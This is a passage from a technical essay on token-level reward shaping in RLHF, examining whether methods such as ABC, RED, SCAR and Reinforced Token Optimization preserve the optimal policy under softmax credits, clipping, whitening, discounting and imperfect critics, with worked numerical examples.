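To prove that a reward from any additive attribution method is potential-based shaping, Koo and colleagues define the potential as a running sum,

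Φ(sₜ) = w·(φ₁ + … + φₜ),

where w is the weight on the attributions. The difference between successive potentials is w·φₜ, as required.

This has the same gap as ABC's proof. The attributions are computed from the whole text, so the prefix alone doesn't determine their running sum. Suppose the model could also stop after "I like" and receive the 0.9 from the table. The attribution for "I" would then be ½·[0.3 + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.35, but in the full sentence it is 0.32, so the prefix "I" would need two different potentials.

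The proof also assumes that the attributions up to a given token add up to roughly the reward for that step. This is wrong before the last token, because the ordinary reward there is zero. At the last token it is roughly right when φ₀ is near zero, but then the running sum reaches the full score and leaves a final potential of about w·r(x,y), where the theorem requires zero. LIME's fitted formula also need not match the full text's score exactly, and if the error varies between responses, it becomes a small second reward.

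Koo and colleagues dismiss the unweighted term in one sentence of their proof, arguing that any linear transformation of the reward preserves the optimal policy. That is true for positive scaling without a KL penalty, but they train with one.

Finally, the proof covers raw attributions, but the training uses softmax shares of the score. The softmax adds another dependence on later tokens, because its denominator includes every token in the response. It also makes the shares add up to exactly one, however inaccurate the attributions are. The attribution part of the reward therefore has the right total because of the softmax, which does not appear in the proof.

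### What the softmax does to the credits

A softmax preserves the order of the attributions and discards their signs. When the score is negative, multiplying by it reverses the order. Take an invented response of three tokens, one helpful, one neutral and one harmful, that scores −1.5:

| | Helpful | Neutral | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.50 | 0 | −2.00 | −1.50 |
| Softmax share | 59% | 36% | 5% | 100% |
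| Share × score | −0.89 | −0.54 | −0.07 | −1.50 |

The harmful token, which caused the low score, gets the smallest penalty, and the helpful one gets the largest. SCAR doesn't have this problem because it uses the Shapley values directly as rewards.

Average test scores in Koo and colleagues' experiments were well above zero, so the reversal may have been uncommon there. When the score is positive, harmful tokens still receive a positive reward, but a smaller one.

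The wrong word after "not" can also earn more credit when both responses have positive scores. With the original scores of 0.6 and −0.6, the softmax happens to put the words in the right order, because every token's share has the sign of its response's score. Adding 5 to every score, including that of the masked text, changes neither the reward model's preferences nor the attributions, but the responses now score 5.6 and 4.4. "Bad" gets 31% of its response's score and "good" gets 77% of its own, so their credits are 1.74 and 3.38. "Good" still leads, by 3.59 to 2.51, when the shares have a weight of 0.8 and the rest of the score is given at the last token.

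In long responses, the softmax produces a split that is close to uniform unless some attributions are large. Suppose one token out of 200 has an attribution of 1 and the others have 0. That token accounts for the whole score, yet its share is e/(e + 199), or 1.3%, compared with 0.5% for each of the others.

### Once, or at every token?

Whether the totals match also depends on how the unweighted term enters. Koo and colleagues' equation for the dense reward is

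r′(s,a) = w₁·(attribution score)·r(s,a) + w₂·r(s,a),

and they say that they broadcast the reward over the sequence. In their setup, r(s,a) is the reward at one token, which is zero before the end apart from the KL penalty. But then the first term would be zero there as well, and the reward would not be dense. So in the first term r(s,a) must stand for the score of the whole response. If it means the same in the second term, every token receives w₂·r(x,y).

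Adding the unweighted term once per response gives a total of w₁·r(x,y) + w₂·r(x,y) = r(x,y), so the optimal policy for whole responses stays the same. If the term is added at each of n tokens instead, the total is (w₁ + n·w₂)·r(x,y), which grows with length. With w₂ = 0.2, a 100-token response that scores 1.0 would receive 20.8, and a 200-token response that scores 0.6 would receive 24.5, so the optimal policy would favour the worse response because it is longer.

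The paper's discussion of its results suggests that the unweighted score is added only once, at the last token. Most of the learned combinations put a lot of credit on that token, but the combination of SHAP, LIME and attention spread it more evenly. Koo and colleagues attribute this to the search giving the unweighted score a weight of zero. Their explanation fits a score added only at the last token, since removing one added at every token would make the credits less even. The line of code that adds the score is still worth checking before reusing the method, because the invariance claim depends on it.

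### Later attribution methods

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, avoid the softmax's sign problem by using the size of each attribution. Their reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. With one gradient computation, they estimate for every token in the step how much that score would change if a padding token replaced it. Each token's weight is the absolute value of its estimate divided by the sum of absolute values in the step. In the three-token example, the harmful token would get 80% of the weight and the largest penalty, but the helpful token would get the other 20% and so a larger penalty than the neutral one. A variant that kept the signs did worse in their tests.

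This method gives every token in a step the full step score plus 0.5 times its weighted share of that score, so the rewards in a step of m tokens add up to (m + 0.5) times the step score rather than to the score itself. Wu and colleagues add these rewards directly to the advantages in GRPO. Longer steps therefore receive more total reward when they score well and more total punishment when they score badly.

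*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) again uses a softmax, but its attributions measure how much each token contributed to a language model's judgment of whether the response meets a criterion, such as whether medical advice mentions a particular risk. If the criterion describes a fault and carries a negative reward, the tokens that best reveal the fault get the largest penalty, as they should. The token rewards add up to the reward for the criterion. But they depend on the finished response, and the method trains on reward-to-go, so it is open to the same objection as SCAR.

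Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, handle the dependence on the future by averaging. They compute Shapley values by replacing actions with alternatives from a baseline policy instead of blanks, then reward each action with its average credit given the state and the action. They state a theorem that this preserves the optimal policy, and test the method in small environments with no text.

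For text, the average depends only on the prefix and the current policy, but the totals shrink. Suppose a model opens with A or B equally often. A leads to c (score 1.0) or d (score 0.8) equally often, and B always leads to a score of 0.9. Relative to the average score of 0.9, the responses Ac, Ad and B are worth 0.1, −0.1 and 0. With the current policy as the baseline, A's reward is 0.025 when c follows and −0.025 when d follows. These cancel in the average, leaving totals of 0.075, −0.075 and 0. The ranking is unchanged, so without a KL penalty the same response is best. With a penalty, the smaller gaps have the same effect, at that point in training, as raising the KL coefficient by a third.

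## Normalization, clipping, scaling and discounting

A token reward can have a valid potential and still train the wrong policy, because RLHF programs often clip, centre or rescale rewards before PPO uses them. We use RED as a test case. Let dₜ be the change in prefix score at token t. We set β_c = 1 and assume the prompt scores 0, so the changes add up to r(x,y).

Most of these operations change the total reward, but the prefix still determines each token's reward. PPO therefore compares tokens consistently, but it optimizes the sum of the altered rewards instead of the original objective. ABC's mixed form and SCAR keep the total correct, but reward-to-go is an inaccurate measure of individual tokens.

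### Clipping

A program that clips token rewards at ±c replaces each difference with

clip(dₜ) = max(−c, min(c, dₜ)).

In an example with invented numbers, a response has token rewards of 3, −2.5 and 0.5, which total 1.0. Clipping at ±1 changes them to 1, −1 and 0.5, which total 0.5. A second response to the same prompt has rewards of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Clipping leaves its total at 0.8, so the worse response now scores higher. The intermediate prefix scores no longer cancel, because clipping reduced the rise by 2 points and the fall by only 1.5.

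Real reward models may well produce jumps of this size. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reports that its reward models' outputs before the end token of a summary were almost always negative, whatever the final score. If RED used such a model, a good response would receive much of its reward in one jump at the end token, and clipping would remove most of that jump.

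Clipping also rewards text that raises the prefix score gradually and lowers it abruptly. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −3 add up to 0, but clipping the −3 to −1 raises the total to 2. Although no state recurs in text, the prefix score can rise and fall this way many times, and each repetition would add another 2 points.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested an extreme version of this with PPO agents that cross a small grid to reach a goal. The bonus was max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), which rewards moving toward the goal but doesn't penalize moving away. Around a closed loop, it adds up to half the sum of the absolute changes in potential, so an agent can collect it by walking back and forth. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task. In the grids with lava, agents with a full shaping reward based on the shortest path learned faster than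 agents with no shaping.

Clipping the final score before splitting it is much safer. The token rewards then add up to the clipped score, so dense and ordinary training share an optimum. The clipping itself, rather than the redistribution, can make that optimum differ from the unclipped one. For example, a limit of 5 makes scores of 6 and 9 equal. In RED, the engineer would clip every prefix score and then take differences. With a limit of 1, the first response's prefix scores of 3, 0.5 and 1.0 become 1, 0.5 and 1.0, the token rewards become 1, −0.5 and 0.5, and the total is still 1.0. The engineer could also clip the early rewards and give the last token the rest of the score, provided that last reward isn't clipped too.

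Some PPO programs also clamp the KL term at a minimum of zero, according to *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), a paper on text generation. The log-probability ratio is negative at many tokens, and without the clamp those values partly offset the positive ones. Clamping changes the penalized objective, so the formula for π∗ no longer applies. RED and ordinary PPO still have the same optimum, because RED's differences add the same constant to every response whatever the penalty is.

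(The "clip range" of 0.2 in the ABC and SCAR settings has nothing to do with rewards. It limits how far one PPO update can profit from changing a token's probability.)

### Subtracting a mean

Subtracting m from every token reward changes the total for n tokens to

r(x,y) − m·n.

Subtracting m from every token's reward penalizes length if m is positive and rewards it if m is negative. In an invented example, a ten-token response scores 1.0 and a four-token response scores 0.8. Subtracting 0.1 per token changes the totals to 0 and 0.4. If the reference model chooses the two equally often and the KL coefficient is 0.2, the optimal probability of the ten-token response drops from 73% to 12%. The optimal policy stays the same only when all responses to a prompt have the same length.

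Adding a constant to every reward can change a language model's optimal policy, because the policy affects when a response ends and longer responses receive the constant more times. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that in tasks that end, repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* says that the potential form is necessary "up to the standard positive affine transformation of reward", which can include adding a constant. But it is describing the classical result for tasks that never end, where a constant b adds b/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that such transformations don't affect normalized returns, but the proof assumes a fixed number of steps, so the constant adds the same amount to each return.

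*Whitening* subtracts the mean m of a batch and divides by its standard deviation σ. In the reward-whitening code that Huang and colleagues reproduce from an earlier OpenAI project, a further step adds the mean back:

(rₜ − m)/σ + m = rₜ/σ + m·(1 − 1/σ).

The mean survives, but so does a constant at every token, and over n tokens the constant adds up to n·m·(1 − 1/σ). It vanishes only if m is 0 or σ is 1. With m = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the totals for the two responses are:

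| Operation on every token reward | Ten tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Subtract 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Subtract 0.1, divide by 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Subtract 0.1, divide by 0.5, add 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Divide by 0.5 only | 2.0 | 1.6 |

So even the version that restores the mean prefers the worse response.

Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening on summaries of Reddit posts, using ordinary sparse rewards. The whitened models wrote shorter summaries, and the GPT judge preferred them less often, but at matched lengths the models with and without whitening did about equally well. The formula may explain the shortening. One of their example summaries has 53 tokens, with a reward of 4.5 at the end token and small KL terms elsewhere. If we ignore the KL terms, a batch of such summaries has an m of about 0.085 and a σ of about 0.61. In the units of the original reward, whitening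 subtracts 0.085 × 0.39, or about 0.03, per token. Ten extra tokens would have to raise the score by about a third of a point to offset this.

GRPO has the same problem with *process rewards*, which score the individual steps of a solution. Its process-reward version normalizes over all the step rewards in a group of responses, then gives each token the sum of the normalized rewards from that point on. Suppose the two responses above are solutions, one with ten steps worth 0.1 each and the other with four steps worth 0.2 each. The mean of the 14 step rewards is 0.129. Subtracting it at every step gives the better solution a total of −0.29 and the worse one +0.29, and dividing by a standard deviation doesn't change the signs. Ordinary GRPO would subtract the mean of the two total scores, 0.9, from each total and give the better solution +0.1.

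Shifting the final score once per response avoids these problems. Huang and colleagues do this by adjusting the bias in the reward model's head until the reference summaries' scores average 0. The adjustment makes no difference for RED because it shifts every prefix score, including the prompt's, by the same amount.

An engineer can also shift the potential by adding a constant c to its value at every unfinished prefix. This lowers RED's last reward by c in every response and leaves the others unchanged. The optimal policy stays the same, but learning may speed up or slow down. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives shifts of this kind that help an agent make better use of the shaping reward, depending on its initial value estimates.

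### Dividing by a standard deviation

Division by a positive σ keeps the telescoping sum, apart from a common factor. Like any rescaling, it can move the optimum only when there is a KL penalty, and then the order of operations matters. If the program divides the score by σ and then subtracts β times the KL term, it optimizes the same thing as

r(x,y) − β·σ·(KL term).

When scores have a standard deviation of 2, a nominal KL coefficient of 0.05 acts like 0.1. If the next batch has a standard deviation of 0.5, the same coefficient acts like 0.025, so training has no single objective to converge on. *Don't throw away your value model!* estimates the mean and standard deviation once, with the initial policy, and keeps them constant, which changes the strength of the penalty but leaves it steady. An adaptive KL controller like the one in ABC's experiments would also compensate for slow changes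 in the standard deviation.

The code whitens rewards that already include the KL penalty, so it scales the score and the penalty together. This keeps their balance the same, and σ mostly affects the size of the values the critic predicts. Restoring the mean still adds a constant to each reward.

Normalizing token rewards can distort a comparison between dense and sparse rewards even when their totals agree. Suppose a batch has two 100-token responses with scores of 1 and −1. With ordinary rewards, only two of the 200 token rewards are nonzero, and their standard deviation σ is 0.1. If RED's prefix scores rise by 0.01 per token in one response and fall by 0.01 per token in the other, σ is 0.01. After dividing by σ, the two responses' total rewards differ by 20 for ordinary PPO and 200 for RED. If the KL penalty is added after this step, it is effectively ten times weaker for RED. RED would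 then probably reach higher scores, which a reader could easily mistake for better credit assignment.

Someone who only wants larger or smaller token rewards can change β_c instead. β_c multiplies the potential, and any multiple of a potential is also a potential. Li and colleagues keep β_c between 0 and 1, but 3 would be just as valid. Every token before the last would then get a reward of 3dₜ, the last would get r(x,y) − 3R(sₙ₋₁), and the rewards would sum to r(x,y) − 3R(s₀).

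A weighted sum of potentials is also a potential. In one experiment, Li and colleagues train with one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm, and reward each token with half the change in helpfulness minus half the change in harm. The potential is half the difference between the prefix's helpfulness and harm scores. Dividing each score by its own standard deviation first would still give a potential, but would change how much helpfulness the model gives up to avoid harm.

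### Normalizing advantages instead

Many programs whiten advantages as well as, or instead of, rewards. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that the PPO code in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, whitens advantages, and describes this step as important. Sources use the terms differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, uses "normalization" for fitting rewards between 0 and 1 and "whitening" for giving rewards or advantages zero mean and unit variance. *Don't throw away your value model!* uses "reward normalization" for giving the final score zero mean and unit variance.

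Subtracting a constant from every advantage is far less harmful than subtracting it from every reward. A token's reward counts toward the reward-to-go of every token before it, so subtracting 0.1 from each reward lowers the reward-to-go by 10 when 100 tokens remain, and the model can avoid that penalty by stopping. An advantage affects only its own token. The constant is the same for every possible next token, so its contribution to the policy gradient averages to zero, as the earlier credit C did. Dividing the advantages by σ only changes the step size. In practice the constant doesn't cancel exactly, because each response contributes to its own batch mean and PPO reuses its samples for several updates, but there is no systematic length penalty.

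The weight on a token's update must also not depend on later tokens. In the algorithm printed in *RED*, the policy loss for each response is an average over its tokens, which gives every token in an n-token response a weight of 1/n. The same weights caused the problem with RREDCoT described earlier. In RED, they prevent a constant subtracted from the advantages from cancelling, because a token that leads to a short response carries more weight than one that leads to a long response. The −Φ(s) that shaping adds to the reward-to-go also doesn't cancel until the critic has learned to subtract it. With exact advantages, RED and ordinary PPO would still make identical updates, though neither would follow the gradient of the expected score.

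### Discounting

When γ is below 1, plain score differences exceed the potential form by (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at each unfinished prefix:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

Over a response, RED's discounted total becomes

γⁿ⁻¹·r(x,y) − Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)·[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻²Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The last term rewards the model for passing through high-scoring prefixes, regardless of how good the finished response is. As an invented example, take two three-token responses with γ = 0.9. The first has prefix scores of 0.9 and 0.9 and a final score of 0.8. The second has prefix scores of 0 and a final score of 0.9. The discounted score differences add up to 0.82 for the first and 0.73 for the second, so the first gets the higher total despite its lower final score. With the discount inside the shaping term, the totals would be 0.65 and 0.73.

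A milder discount does more damage when the response is long. At γ = 0.99 and 200 tokens, the final score has a weight of 0.14. A prefix score that stays at 1 from the first token to the second-to-last contributes 0.86 through the extra term. RED would then train the model mainly on the scores of its unfinished text. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* gives the missing discount correction as one reason its own generated rewards carry no guarantee.

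With discounting, keeping a response's total reward the same when redistributing it across tokens no longer guarantees the same optimal policy. At γ = 0.99, moving a credit of 0.8 from the first token to the 200th reduces its contribution to the discounted total from 0.8 to 0.11. Discounting also changes the ordinary objective even without redistribution, because it favours short responses when scores are positive and long ones when they are negative. Even correct shaping at γ = 0.99 therefore preserves only the optimum of the discounted objective.

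Correct shaping has a side effect when γ is below 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward into a progress term, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). Their potentials are negative away from the goal, so at γ = 0.99 an agent that stands still there gets a small bonus at every step. The bonus cancels in the discounted sum over a completed episode, but PPO works with individual rewards and short sums, which still include it, as does any code that normalizes rewards. Some of their agents with a narrow field of view got stuck in loops. Shifting the potential to turn the bonus into a penalty did not stop the looping, so the per-step term can't be the whole explanation. RLHF usually uses γ = 1, which makes the per-step term zero.

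### An imperfect critic

Shaped and unshaped advantages are equal when the critic's predictions are exact. Khabibullaev and Dandekar list four conditions for the GAE estimates to match as well: the critic for the shaped reward must equal the unshaped critic minus Φ, the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, the program must handle time limits correctly, and the rewards must not be normalized.

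The size of the mismatch follows from the GAE formula. If both runs use the same critic and γ = 1, the shaped estimate for token t minus the unshaped one is

−Φ(sₜ₋₁) + (1 − λ)·[Φ(sₜ) + λΦ(sₜ₊₁) + λ²Φ(sₜ₊₂) + …].

The first term is the same for every possible next token. At λ = 1, only this term remains, so shaping favours no token. When λ is below 1, shaping favours tokens that lead to high prefix scores.

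In an invented example, the current prefix scores 0 and the critic predicts 0 everywhere. Token a raises the prefix score to 1, where it stays until the response ends 50 tokens later and the score drops to 0. Token b leaves the prefix score at 0, and the response ends 50 tokens later with a score of 0.5.

| | Token a | Token b |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary PPO, λ = 0.95 | 0 | 0.04 |
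| RED, λ = 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Either reward, λ = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

RED's estimate is wrong until the critic learns that the high prefix score after *a* won't last. Ordinary PPO ranks the options correctly, but its signal is weak. Some trainers set λ to 1 to avoid bias from the critic.

The critic's initialization also matters. Huang and colleagues initialize it from the reward model, a practice that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT. If such a critic starts by predicting exactly the prefix scores, ordinary PPO already has the head start that RED would give it. Combining RED with the same initialization makes the critic's error 2dₜ at each token before the last. This counts the prefix scores twice until the critic adjusts, so a critic for RED should probably start near zero.

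### The settings in the papers

| Setting | ABC | RED | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount γ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| λ | not listed | 0.95 | not listed |
| Reward whitening | off | not listed | not listed |
| Score clipping | none | not listed | not listed |
| Score normalization and scaling | off | not listed | not listed |
| KL coefficient | starts at 0.2, adaptive | 0.02 or 0.1 | 0.05 or 0.2 |
| Over-length penalty | not listed | not listed | −1, summaries only |

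Chan and colleagues report their settings the most explicitly. Their tables show that they didn't use the operations that would have changed ABC's totals, so the problems with ABC come from its dependence on later tokens. They used TRL, whose current defaults are γ = 1, λ = 0.95 and no reward whitening, according to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation.

The pseudocode in the RED paper applies the KL penalty right after mixing the token rewards, with no clipping or normalization in between. The experiments ran on safe-rlhf, an open-source codebase. PaddleNLP's *RLHF* guide describes a PPO implementation modelled on safe-rlhf that supports reward normalization, so safe-rlhf may have a similar option. Anyone who reuses RED should check what the code does to rewards after splitting them among tokens. In verl, another training library, this means inspecting the code that runs before the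 GAE function, which takes token-level rewards, γ and λ as inputs.

Cao and colleagues built their summarization run on Huang and colleagues' code, in which reward whitening is optional. The over-length penalty probably comes from that code too. Huang and colleagues give a summary a fixed score of −1 if it reaches the length limit without an end token, because the reward model's output is undefined in that case. TRL instead subtracts a fixed penalty from the score. Both rules intentionally change the sequence-level reward, and dense training keeps the optimal policy for the changed reward if the token rewards add up to the new score.

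Whether the penalty affects the reward depends on where the code applies it. SCAR uses α = 1 for summaries, which gives the ordinary reward at the last token a weight of zero, so a penalty placed only in that term would disappear. RED at β_c = 1 would also lose the penalty if it computed the differences from the unmodified prefix scores.

If the penalty instead replaces the value of the full response before the Shapley calculation, the totals are right but the deterrent is weak. Suppose an unfinished summary of eight phrases would have scored 3 but gets −1 (invented numbers). The exact Shapley calculation spreads the 4-point loss evenly, 0.5 per phrase. When the model chooses the last phrase, seven-eighths of the penalty falls on earlier phrases, so running over the limit lowers the reward-to-go by only 0.5. Adding the whole penalty separately at the last token would lower it by the full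 4 points.

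## Token rewards taken from trained policies and value estimates

RED, ABC and SCAR take their token rewards from a reward model. A language model already trained on human preferences can also supply them. Each token's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability this model gives the token to the probability the reference model gives it. These log-ratios are potential-based shaping of the original reward if the trained model is exactly optimal for that reward, and of a different reward otherwise.

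### The log-ratio identity

Let r(s,a) be the reward for adding token a to prefix s, and s′ the new prefix. V∗(s) is again the optimal value from s onward, and it is zero for a finished response. In logarithms, the relation from Rafailov and colleagues that corrected RED's short-sighted formula reads

β · log[π∗(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V∗(s′) − V∗(s).

The right-hand side is the original reward plus a potential difference, with Φ = V∗ and γ = 1. For an ordinary sequence-level reward, V∗(s) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over the responses the reference model would generate from s. Φ can therefore be computed from the prefix, given the scores, the reference model and β, which all stay fixed during training. It is zero at the end of the response.

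The two-token example from the discussion of RED illustrates the identity. The first token is A or B, and the second is C or D. The reference policy gives both options equal probability at each step, β = 1, and only the response BC scores above zero.

| Response | Score | Log-ratio, first token | Log-ratio, second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC or AD | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| BC | 2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
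| BD | 0 | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 |

Every total is the score minus 0.95, the value of V∗ at the prompt. B earns credit immediately because it keeps BC possible, and D then loses that credit.

If an engineer trains a new policy on the exact log-ratios with the same reference and the same β, the objective reduces to −β times the KL divergence between the new policy and π∗. Training can only reproduce π∗, which the engineer already has. Log-ratio rewards are useful in practice only when the trained model only approximates π∗, or when the engineer combines them with another reward or a different KL coefficient.

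Rafailov and colleagues also define two rewards as equivalent if they differ by Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for some Φ, and cite the 1999 theorem to conclude that equivalent rewards share an optimal policy. Their definition doesn't require Φ to be zero at the end of the response. Without that condition, every reward would be equivalent to every other, because token generation forms a tree and the running sum of any token reward is therefore a function of the prefix. However, their Theorem 1 requires V∗ to be zero at terminal states, which fixes the argument.

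### When the trained model is not the optimum

Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model is the optimal policy for some token reward, though perhaps not one that people would endorse. The test from the first section leads to a similar conclusion. Log-ratios depend only on the prefix and the token, so they always have the potential form relative to their own total,

β · log[π̂(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

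where π̂ is the trained model. They are shaping for r(x,y) only if this total equals r(x,y) minus a constant for the prompt, and that happens only if π̂ = π∗. All of the error is therefore in the totals.

Suppose the trained model in the example starts with B 60% of the time instead of the correct 81%, and is otherwise exact. The total becomes 0.75 for BC, −0.22 for AC and −1.25 for BD. AC and BD both score zero, but AC's total is now 1.03 higher than BD's. The gap between BC and AC shrinks from 2 to 0.97.

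DPO, the usual way to get such a model, learns from a finite set of response pairs, and its loss depends only on the sum of the log-ratios over each response. The individual token rewards follow from the requirement that probabilities add up to one, and no annotator checks them. They can still look sensible. In a qualitative example, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 dollars and the position to a management role. The log-ratios of their DPO model changed noticeably at the altered words and barely elsewhere.

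The same paper has some evidence that a wider search over a DPO model's outputs improves them only up to a point. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and extends the most probable ones, raised the win rate of the model's summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points with five beams. With more beams, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimization of the learned reward.

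### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, build a training method on this idea, called Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). They first train a DPO model π_dpo, then run PPO with the token reward

β₁ · log[π_dpo(yₜ|sₜ₋₁)/π_ref(yₜ|sₜ₋₁)] − β₂ · log[π(yₜ|sₜ₋₁)/π_ref(yₜ|sₜ₋₁)].

The second term is the usual KL penalty. The reward at the last token can also include β₃·r(x,y), where r comes from a separate, small reward model.

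Zhong and colleagues claim that RTO learns a near-optimal policy from limited data, not that it keeps the optimal policy of ordinary PPO. Their theorem is about a different algorithm, which fits a linear token reward and lowers its estimates where data are sparse. The practical version replaces that procedure with DPO, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

They also prove that token rewards can greatly reduce the number of samples a search needs. In their setting, the reward for each token is its log-probability under a strong judge model. Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding tokens cannot raise a prefix's total, and a learner can discard every response that starts with a low-scoring prefix. In their example, which has two possible tokens and three-token responses, the learner needs at most four samples instead of eight. This advantage comes from the information the rewards give about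 the judge, and an arbitrary dense reward with a valid potential would not provide it.

To find RTO's optimum, add up the rewards over a response and apply the formula for the KL-penalized optimum:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_dpo(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^(β₁/β₂) · exp(β₃·r(x,y)/β₂).

If β₃ = 0 and β₁ = β₂, the optimal policy is the DPO model, so running PPO adds nothing. If β₁ is larger than β₂, the optimal policy moves further from the reference than the DPO model does, in the same direction. With β₃ = 1, which Zhong and colleagues suggest, the log-ratios are added to the reward model's score as a second reward.

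Even a perfect DPO model then changes the optimum. If it is exact for the same scores at KL coefficient β, its log-ratios add up to r(x,y)/β minus a constant, and the combined reward is (β₁/β + β₃)·r(x,y). This has the same effect as a weaker KL penalty. An imperfect model can favour the wrong response. In the following invented example, a prompt has two responses with scores of 1.0 and 0.8, the reference chooses them equally often, β₂ = 0.2 and β₃ = 1. The exact DPO model has β = 0.2 and so prefers the better response 73% of the time. The faulty one prefers the worse response 80% of the time. The table gives the optimal probability of the better response:

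| β₁ | RTO, exact DPO model | RTO, faulty DPO model | RS-PPO, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 66% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 58% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 40% | 73% |

The last column shows RS-PPO, a variant that Zhong and colleagues test. At the last token, it subtracts the sum of the DPO log-ratios, so the response's total reward is again the reward model's score. This is exact shaping, where the potential of an unfinished prefix is β₁ times the sum of the log-ratios so far and the potential of a finished response is zero. No error in the DPO model can therefore change the optimal policy.

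RS-PPO and RTO performed about equally well. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, RS-PPO scored 27.5 and RTO 27.0 after adjustment for length. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, RS-PPO scored 19.2 and RTO 20.3. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the DPO rewards help mainly through shaping rather than by changing the total. If so, the correction at the last token is worth making, since it gives up little performance and removes RTO's dependence on the DPO model's accuracy.

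That dependence could matter for response length. Zhong and colleagues write that the reward model's score keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short. The log-ratios may cause these extremes because small errors accumulate. An average error of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, before multiplication by β₁.

### Log-ratios from demonstrations

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li and colleagues apply the identity to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They set β to 1 and use no reference model, so the identity becomes

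log π_SFT(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward for which the fine-tuned model π_SFT would be optimal, so the identity holds by construction and isn't evidence that r is what the people who wrote the examples wanted. If the objective includes a matching entropy bonus, the shared optimal policy is π_SFT itself, so any improvement over π_SFT has to come from changing the objective.

Li and colleagues do change it. Log-probabilities are never positive, so without the bonus they favour short responses. They therefore subtract the log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

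r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

Both models stay frozen while the new policy trains, and the credits are prefix-computable. But each model has its own implied reward, so r̂ is a shaped version of the difference between those two rewards, not of r. Without a penalty, the best response is the one whose probability grew by the largest factor in the second half of fine-tuning. A response whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand would score higher than one that rose from 20% to 30%.

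The paper offers a bound to justify using an inexact reward. If an update raises the total of r̂ by m, it raises the total of r by at least m − 2H·ε, where H is the response length and ε is the largest error at any token. For 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound guarantees an improvement only if m exceeds 10, which will rarely happen. The bound also counts the potential differences as errors, although they don't change which policy is optimal.

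### Potentials written down explicitly

Some 2026 papers start from a potential or something close to one. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Paired-Credit Policy Optimization (PaCPO) to train an agent to reach workable agreements in conversation. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict how much longer a response will run and proposes using its output for shaping. RREDCoT scores a chain of reasoning by how likely a known answer is given that chain.

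| Construction | Φ before the end | Φ at the end | Prefix-computable | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaCPO | 0.25 if the current plan works, ±0.10 for a comparison | 0 | Yes, apart from one label | Within a batch only |
| Length Value Model | Predicted length value, from −1 to 0, times a weight | 0 | Yes | If the engineer follows the advice |
| RREDCoT, raw differences | Probability of the known answer plus that of the known solution | Not reset to 0 | Yes | Depends on the scoring model |
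| RREDCoT, normalized weights | None | None | No | Not applicable |

In one of Kang and colleagues' scenarios, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch, and the right plan depends on whether Maya can attend. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan works in both. After each of the agent's turns, the trainer prompts the agent, outside the conversation, for the plan it would record if the conversation ended there. A program checks the plan, and Φ is 0.25 if the plan works in its own version of the scenario. Φ rises by another 0.10 if the plan from the paired conversation would fail in that version, and falls by 0.10 if only the paired conversation's plan would work. These 0.10 adjustments apply only once the private fact is available in both conversations.

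Kang and colleagues set the potential Φ to zero before the first turn and after the last. In their example, potentials of 0.25 and 0.35 after the first two turns change the rewards from 0, 0, 1 to 0.25, 0.10, 0.65. They claim only that each conversation's total reward stays the same, which is correct.

PaCPO also has the stronger property, although Φ depends on a randomly sampled plan and a second conversation as well as the conversation itself. Both are fixed before the agent's next turn, so they can count as part of the state. The trainer stores each value of Φ and uses it both when the agent enters a state and when it leaves, so the shaping shifts the reward-to-go equally for every possible next turn. If the trainer sampled a new plan when the agent left, the two values would often differ, and the difference would add noise to the total.

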